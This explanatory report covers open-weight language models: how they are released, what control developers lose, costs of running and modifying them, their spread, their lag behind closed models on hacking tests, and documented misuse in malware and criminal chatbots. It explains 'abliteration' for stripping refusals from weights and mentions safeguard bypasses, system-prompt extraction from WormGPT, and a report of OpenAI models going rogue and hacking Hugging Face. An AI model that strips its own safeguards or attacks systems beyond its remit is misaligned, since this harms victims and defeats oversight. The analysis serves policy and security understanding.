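# Open-weight language models: their spread, their misuse, and whether attackers and defenders reach an equilibrium

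## What an open-weight model is, and what its developer gives up

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, and its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it produces. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Meta have all released models this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed. The weights stay on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and customers use the models by sending requests over the internet. The difference matters for safety because a developer can shut down a service but can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

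### Weights, and what people do with them

A developer trains a model by feeding it very large amounts of text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's predictions become good. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, call the weights the fundamental numerical parameters of a model and stress that they hold what it has learned. The weights are stored as a file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). That is a little over half a byte per parameter. The file fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model takes far more expensive hardware.

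To run a model (a process called inference), software splits the input into short pieces called tokens, uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of these steps needs a connection to the company that trained the model.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset to change what it does. A law firm might use it to get better contract drafts, or a university to improve how well a model handles a minority language. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training because most of the learning has already happened.

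Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It needs only the teacher's outputs, so people can also distil closed models by sending them large numbers of requests. The operator of a closed service might notice this and cut the sender off, but nobody can do that when the teacher has been downloaded.

### Degrees of openness

Language models range from fully closed to fully open. The researcher Irene Solaiman described this range in 2023 as a gradient of release, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides it into seven steps. At the first step, the developer uses the model only internally. At the second, the public can use it through an app, and at the third, other programs can call it through a programming interface (an API). At the fourth, customers can fine-tune the model through an API without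 receiving the weights, as with OpenAI's GPT-5. The fifth step is the open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Meta's Llama 4. At the last two steps, the developer also publishes the training data and code, with restrictions on use at the sixth and none at the seventh.

Developers can also restrict access by vetting applicants. They can cancel an approved applicant's login later, but an applicant who has received a copy of the weights keeps it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the same distinction between models that people use through a service and models that they can download.

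Many developers and journalists call everything past that line "open-source", but the label is disputed. In software, the term means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code from which a program is built. A model's weights are closer to the finished product. Without the training data and training code, nobody can reproduce the weights, check what went into them, or rebuild the model in a different way. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes the documentation that usually comes with a release as typically insufficient for replication. According to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), for example, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and three pieces of the software behind its training, which is generous by industry standards, and made use of the model subject to its own licence. The article does not list training data among the released items,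 though its headline calls the model open-source.

Developers withhold training data for reasons that include privacy and commercial advantage, and advocates of openness disagree about how much to ask for. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the code, but accepts a description of the data if it is detailed enough for others to recreate something similar. Critics think this defeats the purpose of the term "open source". The term "open-weight" avoids the dispute because it describes only what the developer has released.

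### What ends when the weights are public

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the levers that a developer holds as long as it hosts a model itself. They argue against publishing the weights of the most capable models, but the list does not depend on that conclusion. The main items, and their fate after publication, are these:

| Lever | While the model is closed | After the weights are public |
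|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can examine requests for signs of abuse | The developer sees nothing of what happens on other people's machines |
| Bans | Closing an account cuts off that account's access | A ban reaches only the developer's own service |
| Filters | Every request passes through the developer's filters | Each holder decides whether to run a filter at all |
| Updates | One change reaches all users at once | The developer can offer a new version, but nobody has to install it |
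| Withdrawal | Switching off the service ends its use | Existing copies go on working |

Anthropic had to use the last of these levers in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and it objected that the technique had turned up only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Moon (2026) reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* that the Commerce Department had then lifted the restrictions and that access was due to return on 1 July. According to Kanchwala's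 *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the models returned with a new classifier, a separate program Anthropic had built to screen for attempts to exploit software.

Whether or not the order was wise, it worked. Within three weeks Anthropic had withdrawn two models from everyone, changed their safeguards and begun to restore access. No government could have achieved this with a model whose weights were public. A copy of the file works as well as the original, runs without sending information to anyone, and can be passed on by whoever holds it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier for casual users, but a determined person will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Similarly, if a flaw is found after release, products built on the old version keep the flaw until their makers choose to replace that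 version.

A developer can still use a licence to restrict what others do with its published weights. Meta's licence for its Llama models excluded military uses, but Chinese researchers allegedly developed such uses anyway, which Özcan and colleagues take as evidence that licence terms are hard to enforce. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model, and researchers do not yet know whether they can make safeguards that last. A developer's safety tests therefore apply to the model it published and, as Toh and Jain point out, reveal little about the versions that others derive from it.

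### What users gain

Anthropic's customers had reason to see the June order differently, because those who had built their work on Fable 5 lost the model in an evening, through no fault of their own. When Moonshot published Kimi K3 the following month, the head of the start-up OsmanticAI called it a local version of Fable 5 and urged people to download it so that nobody could ever take it from them. 智东西's *Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数砸向全球，硅谷巨头看傻了* (2026) quotes the post. Users can depend on an open-weight release because its developer cannot take it back. But a downloaded model does not improve by itself, and *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns of a dead end for organisations that rely on fine-tuning one outside release after another. If the developer stops publishing, they can keep the last version and train it further, but they cannot rebuild it with a different mix of data or a different design.

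Privacy is perhaps the most straightforward benefit of open weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to another company. It can also adapt the model to its own style of medical notes without asking permission, and it decides when to change versions.

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which most universities, most companies and many countries cannot afford. When a developer publishes a model's weights, all of them can start from the finished model. Other firms can also sell access to it. 智东西 reports that Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, three firms that run AI models for paying customers, supported Kimi K3 from the day of its release. When several firms can sell the same model, none of them can set the price alone. Closed developers face competitive pressure too. *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’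 open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes Chinese companies releasing increasingly strong models at sharply lower cost. In July 2026 more than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter asking US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely, arguing that this would harm competition and push innovation abroad. Some signatories have an obvious interest in the matter (Nvidia sells the chips on which such models run), but that does not make the argument wrong.

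Open weights also help researchers explain and reproduce their results. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text and returns text through a hidden procedure, which may involve several models and extra processing steps. A scientist who gets a strange answer from such a system cannot tell which part is responsible. With the weights, the scientist can see the full set of probabilities behind each word, and others can repeat the experiment on exactly the same model years later. More outsiders can also look for dangerous flaws. Bengio and colleagues expect them to find more, but note that this is not guaranteed.

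The economic value of all this is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they looked to open-source software instead, citing an estimate that it contributes about 2.2% of GDP in the long run. The comparison is suggestive at best, because most open-weight models are released without the equivalent of source code.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

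The argument over release began with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI withheld the largest version, citing the risk of malicious use, and published progressively larger versions in stages while it watched what happened. Critics called the caution exaggerated, and in August two outsiders released a replica that had cost about $50,000 in computing. On 5 November OpenAI published the weights of the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters and is tiny by current standards, and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It offered the successor, GPT-3, only as a service.

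In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on a public file-sharing network. Gated access of this kind protects the weights only as long as every recipient keeps them private. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for general download under a licence.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company then little known outside the field, published R1 in January 2025 under a licence with almost no conditions. The model did about as well on a number of tests as o1, a closed model OpenAI had released only months earlier. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models called gpt-oss, its first since GPT-2. Because it could not correct a mistake after release, the company first trained malicious versions of the models itself, and it reported that they stayed below its threshold for high-risk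 capabilities.

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to the public as a service in mid-July 2026 and released the weights for free download on 27 July, less than two weeks later. The staged release of GPT-2 had taken almost nine months. Kimi K3 has more than 1,800 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had held back. Moonshot wrote on its Kimi blog that the model still trailed the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol.

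Anyone can download an open-weight model without asking permission, including a bank's security team and the gang that wants to rob the bank. Both can study the model, adapt it and use it. Optimists expect the two sides to hold each other in check, while pessimists expect attackers to gain the advantage because they need to succeed only once.

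## Who can now run, change and build language models

Anyone with a spare disk and a decent internet connection can download Kimi K3. Very few of them can run it, and almost none could have trained it. Modifying a model falls somewhere in between and is surprisingly cheap for small models. People who talk about "access" to language models tend to merge these four abilities, which causes confusion, because most people who can download a model close to the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) cannot run it.

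### Running a model

Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights take about a day and a half to download at 100 megabits per second. The weights then have to fit into fast memory, because the processor reads them repeatedly as it produces text and a disk is too slow for that. Most people who run large models use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and have fast memory attached. GPUs and similar chips are called accelerators.

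OpenAI's two gpt-oss models need little hardware by current standards. The small one runs in 16 GB of memory, which a good laptop has, and the large one fits on a single 80 GB GPU. Such a GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars to buy or a few dollars an hour to rent. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would fill twenty of these GPUs, and the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, which cost millions of dollars to buy or a few hundred dollars an hour to rent, and the operator must know how to make them work together. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

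Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at the common precision of 16 bits per parameter. The *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists a 27-billion-parameter model at about one bit per parameter, which takes up 3.9 GB and produces about 44 tokens a second on a laptop. Compression this severe usually reduces quality somewhat. In July 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) ran versions of Chinese models with 30 billion and 106 billion parameters on his own laptop. Running a model this way takes little skill, because free programs will download it and open a chat window.

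People without the hardware can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model for them. This is by far the cheapest option for occasional use of a model as large as Kimi K3, but the host can log requests and close accounts, which restores some of the supervision that open weights remove. Renting GPUs gives the user more privacy, because the cloud company does not normally inspect what its customers run. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran them on cloud GPUs at 8 bits per parameter instead of 16.

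### Modifying a model and training a new one

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes more memory than running it, because the computer must also keep track of how each weight should change. Most people therefore leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, that alters the model's behaviour. In 2023 QLoRA, a method of this kind, was used to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters on a single 48 GB GPU in a day. Renting the GPU for that long would now cost well under $100. A competent programmer can train an adapter by following a tutorial, and collecting good training examples often takes longer than the training.

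Removing refusals can be even easier. CAISI warns that GLM-5.2, like other open-weight models, is vulnerable to "abliteration", in which someone finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. People who can't do this themselves can download a version that someone else has already edited.

Developers with more money can improve an existing model considerably. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis reports that it uses the same base model and that the company attributes every gain to post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on general text. Z.ai has the staff and computers of a leading laboratory, but other well-funded groups could have started from nearly the same place because GLM-5.2's weights were public.

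Training a model from scratch is still expensive. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, published in December 2024, took 2.8 million GPU-hours, at a cost of $5.6 million. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took about three times as many. At the same price per operation, V4-Pro's training would have cost about $16 million. This figure excludes experiments, failed runs, data and salaries, which can easily cost more than the final run. Epoch AI estimates, more speculatively, that xAI's closed model Grok 4 took about fifty times as many operations as V4-Pro. A rich start-up or a medium-sized country could probably afford to train a model like V4-Pro if it could hire people who knew how, but only a few companies can afford the largest runs.

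### How widely open-weight models have spread

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. The share of new fine-tuned versions and other adaptations that were based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese models handled about 73% of the text going through the most popular open-weight models in January 2026.

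These counts treat any request for a model's files on Hugging Face's servers as a download. An automated test that fetches a model every night adds thirty downloads a month, while a bank that fetches it once and serves ten thousand employees adds one. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems, though they find that other measures of use show the same trends. Models under 10 billion parameters make up about 75% of downloads. Across all kinds of models on its site, Hugging Face (2026) puts the median size of a downloaded model at 406 million parameters, smaller than the GPT-2 that OpenAI held back in 2019. The billions of downloads are therefore very weak evidence of how many people run anything like Kimi K3.

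More recent figures are larger and harder to compare. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba's models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, an average of 500 million a month. Lambert and Brand had counted 154 million for Alibaba's Qwen family in February. Qwen may have grown very fast, but part of the difference probably comes from counting more models or more download sites. Hugging Face's figures for 2026 were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

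Counts of Qwen derivatives also vary by source. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Hugging Face counted 113,000 in March, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen". In August it counted 151,448, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to an extract from its report that Constellation Research published. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) argues that this growth is self-reinforcing, because wide adoption leads to more improvement, which attracts more users.

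Most publicly uploaded models get little use. theCUBE Research reports that Hugging Face had 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, and that about 86% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Only 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A regulator could track mainstream use by watching that small fraction, but this would do little against misuse, because a dangerous derivative can do harm with only a few users.

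In January 2026 the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 machines in 130 countries that ran Ollama, a free program for self-hosting models, and answered requests from the open internet. They had scanned for 293 days, so not all of these machines were online at once. Many owners had presumably exposed them by mistake. Such a scan does not detect properly configured private installations, so the total number of self-hosted models is higher by an unknown amount.

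### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that performs about as well on the same tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it for hacking in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI cares about the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards.

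One of AISI's two kinds of test consisted of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, breaking cryptography, and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI chose these from a collection of 96 tasks to allow comparison with older models. It rated 18 as suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years of experience, and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

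The other test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company's network. The model starts with a foothold in the network of about 20 machines and has to complete a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

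That summary slightly overstates DeepSeek's performance. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even then. The apparent narrowing is also based on only two recent open-weight models. However, CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with different tests, which put its hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6.

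The open-weight models were cheaper. A full 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. The per-task figures are more informative, because a full run can cost little and still stall early. AISI based all these costs on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so the real costs may differ.

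AISI lists several limits to its study. It did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It had fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the network results as weaker evidence. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI did not cover other subjects, such as biology, in the study. It also does not predict whether open-weight models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that appeared in April 2026 and made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen by then.

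UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 together and published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They updated it on 12 August. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program. Some of the figures for the other models come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

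| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | None | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 performed better than any earlier open-weight model but far worse than the best closed ones. The institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than these scores suggest. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. It completed only one run, but that still matters because an attacker can try again, at least against a target as poorly defended as this one. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small,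 weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it initial access.

GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August, and in Z.ai's own results the lag appeared to have almost vanished. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, with a score of 84.5%, but came behind them on ExploitBench. Z.ai may have had to test the closed models with their safeguards on, which would have lowered their scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a larger lag in October, using an index that combines several hacking tests. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that index, but was 6 to 7 months behind closed models. Counting back from its release, that puts it level with the closed models of January or February 2026, before the April jump.

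### The lag on general tests

Epoch AI also estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

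The estimated lag depends on how "not significantly better" is defined. Index scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

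Epoch AI thinks even this may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see and so cannot train on, even by accident. *How far behind are open models?* tries to measure that effect with 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

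CAISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2. The model matched or slightly beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several public tests of competition mathematics, but it scored 42% against 61% for Opus 4.8 on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test. The private results deserve more weight in decisions about safety, since attackers and defenders rarely face problems from a published test.

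### Why followers catch up

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of how capabilities spread. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how much performance those operations yield. Performance is therefore *p* = *f*(*i*), where *f* improves over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

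Better efficiency makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also gives every developer, including the leaders, more performance for a given budget (the performance effect). Suppose that costs fall by a factor of ten every two years. A capability that costs $100 million to train today will cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four, so progressively smaller developers will be able to reach it. But after those four years, a developer with $100 million can train a model that would have cost $10 billion today, so the richest developer will still reach new capabilities first.

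On this account, followers can catch up with leaders only where performance has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader with a hundred times more money could barely improve on that. Most language model tasks have no such ceiling in sight. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders might pull further ahead because they increase their spending faster than others, keep their best algorithms secret and, in some cases, design their own chips.

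Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only the models they have trained themselves. They then relax this assumption, because when a leading developer publishes its weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it. A hobbyist with $1,000 then only has to wait for one developer with enough money to publish a good model, rather than for the cost of training one to fall to $1,000. The lag therefore depends heavily on whether a few companies, most of them Chinese, keep publishing the weights of their best models.

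Falling costs alone do not seem to explain how quickly those companies follow. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored almost as high on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one eleventh as much computing as GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Pilz and colleagues cite a company's claim to have matched GPT-3 at a tenth of the cost after two years. At that rate, Moonshot should have needed about two years to match GPT-5 with so little computing. Either efficiency now improves several times faster than that, or followers get help from elsewhere.

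Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, or training on its answers, to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests that this would explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and poorly at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers to them would be largely missing from Moonshot's training data. This explanation fits the scores but doesn't prove the accusation, because Moonshot might simply have trained less on hacking. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern. CAISI places it six months behind in overall ability but only four in hacking.

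Followers also learn from each other. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that openly published techniques have informed other AI developers, and that the most popular papers on its site come largely from Chinese organisations such as ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Leading American companies publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in some detail in 2019, but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. These companies' methods still leak out when employees change jobs, and competitors often reinvent them. Knowing that something is possible also helps followers spend their money on approaches that are likely to work.

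### What release dates leave out

The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models can be large even when the lag is only a few months, because closed models sometimes improve in jumps. It can also be small after a long lag if progress stalls, so the lag alone doesn't measure how much better the best closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June 2026 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released the week before GLM-5.2, scored 60.

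Comparing release dates can also understate the American lead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have much better models internally than Z.ai or Moonshot, but often take months to release them. Chinese developers can keep improving their own models in that time, so their apparent lag shrinks even if they are no closer to what the American laboratories can build. But an unreleased model is of little use to defenders unless someone gives them access, so the public release date may still be the right one for judging how much warning they get.

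The lag also doesn't show when ordinary people can use a capability, because AISI and Epoch AI count from the day a model becomes available, whatever hardware it needs. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched the frontier within a year. A company with a rack of accelerators might therefore be four to seven months behind the best closed models, while someone with a gaming computer is closer to a year behind.

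## What open-weight models have been used for maliciously

Spies, propagandists and sellers of criminal software have used open-weight language models, but investigators have identified the model in only a few cases. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-generated scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but say systematic data on how common or severe they are is limited. Many accounts of such crimes don't name the model, so readers can't tell whether its weights were public.

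News stories often mix up three kinds of evidence. Investigators have found some models being used in real attacks. Researchers have demonstrated in laboratories that a model can do something harmful, which shows that an attack is possible but not that anyone has carried it out. Criminals also advertise AI tools to each other, but their claims are unreliable.

### Intrusion and malware

The best-documented case is LameHug, a program that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, discovered in July 2025. Someone posing as a ministry representative had emailed it to government bodies from a hacked account. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the program sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. These commands gathered information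 about the computer and collected office documents for the program to send to its operators. CERT-UA attributed the activity with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) attributes it to APT28 without that qualification. Google's analysts, who call the program PromptSteal, had not seen malware query a language model in a live operation before.

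Qwen's contribution was modest, since a competent programmer could have written the same commands by hand. Generating them anew on each computer might help malware evade scanners that look for known code, but nobody has shown that it did so here. LameHug accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, probably with stolen access tokens, so a host could have blocked the requests. The case is firm evidence that a state-backed group used an open-weight model, but it does little to show that the group needed a model it could download.

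In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that its operators can demand payment. According to ESET (2025), PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, to write scripts that searched through files, copied some of them out and encrypted them. ESET found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, but it had seen no attacks and thought the program might be a proof of concept.

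PromptLock turned out to be an academic prototype. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues built it at New York University to test whether open-weight models could run a ransomware attack from start to finish without human help, and described it in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025). According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, they uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work, and it did not function outside the laboratory. The mistake was discovered two days after ESET's announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET added a correction but still calls the samples the first known AI-powered ransomware. That may be true of the technique, but PromptLock should not be counted as an attack. Analysts can often find a model's name in a program's code, but they can't tell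 from the code alone who wrote the program or whether anyone has used it on a victim.

The cases from 2026 involve more capable models and real victims. In June the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's closed coding agent, alongside DeepSeek V4-Pro to find ways around defences, rework attack code and produce phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The attackers took employee data from a Thai government system and broke into an Afghan system for citizens' complaints. They also targeted organisations in Taiwan and financial firms in Europe, Australia and Asia.

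The attackers' own files are very strong evidence. But DeepSeek also sells access to V4-Pro through its own service, so the model's name in a log doesn't show that anyone had downloaded the weights. The same doubt applies to other DeepSeek cases. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July on a Chinese-speaking attacker who had used the company's models against Asian organisations. *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (BigGo ファイナンス, 2026) mentions that the security company Palo Alto Networks had recorded an autonomous agent that used DeepSeek and targeted more than 460 systems. The two accounts may describe the same campaign.

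TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, makes the broadest claim. It says Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of more staff or new orders. TeamT5 thinks the groups prefer DeepSeek because it performs well, costs little and has relatively weak safeguards against hacking requests, according to a summary by BigGo ファイナンス. All three reasons could apply to DeepSeek's hosted service as much as to its downloadable weights. The same groups use ChatGPT and Claude Code where those are more useful.

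Some AI-driven intrusions don't involve open-weight models. Palmer (2026), in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*, reported that OpenAI said its own models were behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

### Fraud and criminal chatbots

Public accounts of AI-assisted fraud rarely identify the model, so the best evidence about the use of open-weight models comes from the trade in criminal chatbots. In July 2023 the email security firm SlashNext reported that WormGPT, a chatbot for sale on a criminal forum, was built on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose weights the research group EleutherAI had published in 2021. The seller said he had trained it further on material about malware. SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice, and found the result persuasive. The test showed that the product worked, but it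 is not evidence that any customer used it to defraud someone. The seller closed the service in August 2023.

Other sellers kept using the name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks got two newer chatbots called WormGPT to reveal their hidden instructions. It concluded that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and that the other passed its customers' requests to xAI's Grok. xAI can cut off a seller who relies on Grok, but Mistral can't cut off one who runs Mixtral on his own machines.

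Google Threat Intelligence Group followed English- and Russian-language forums in 2025 and found that the market for such tools had matured. Sellers offered free versions with advertising and charged for extra features. They advertised almost every notable tool as useful for phishing. The group does not say which models these tools used. The advertisements also don't show that the tools work, and some may be meant only to defraud buyers. Cisco's security researchers tried to buy access to FraudGPT, one of the best-known tools, and concluded that the seller was running a scam.

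### Influence operations

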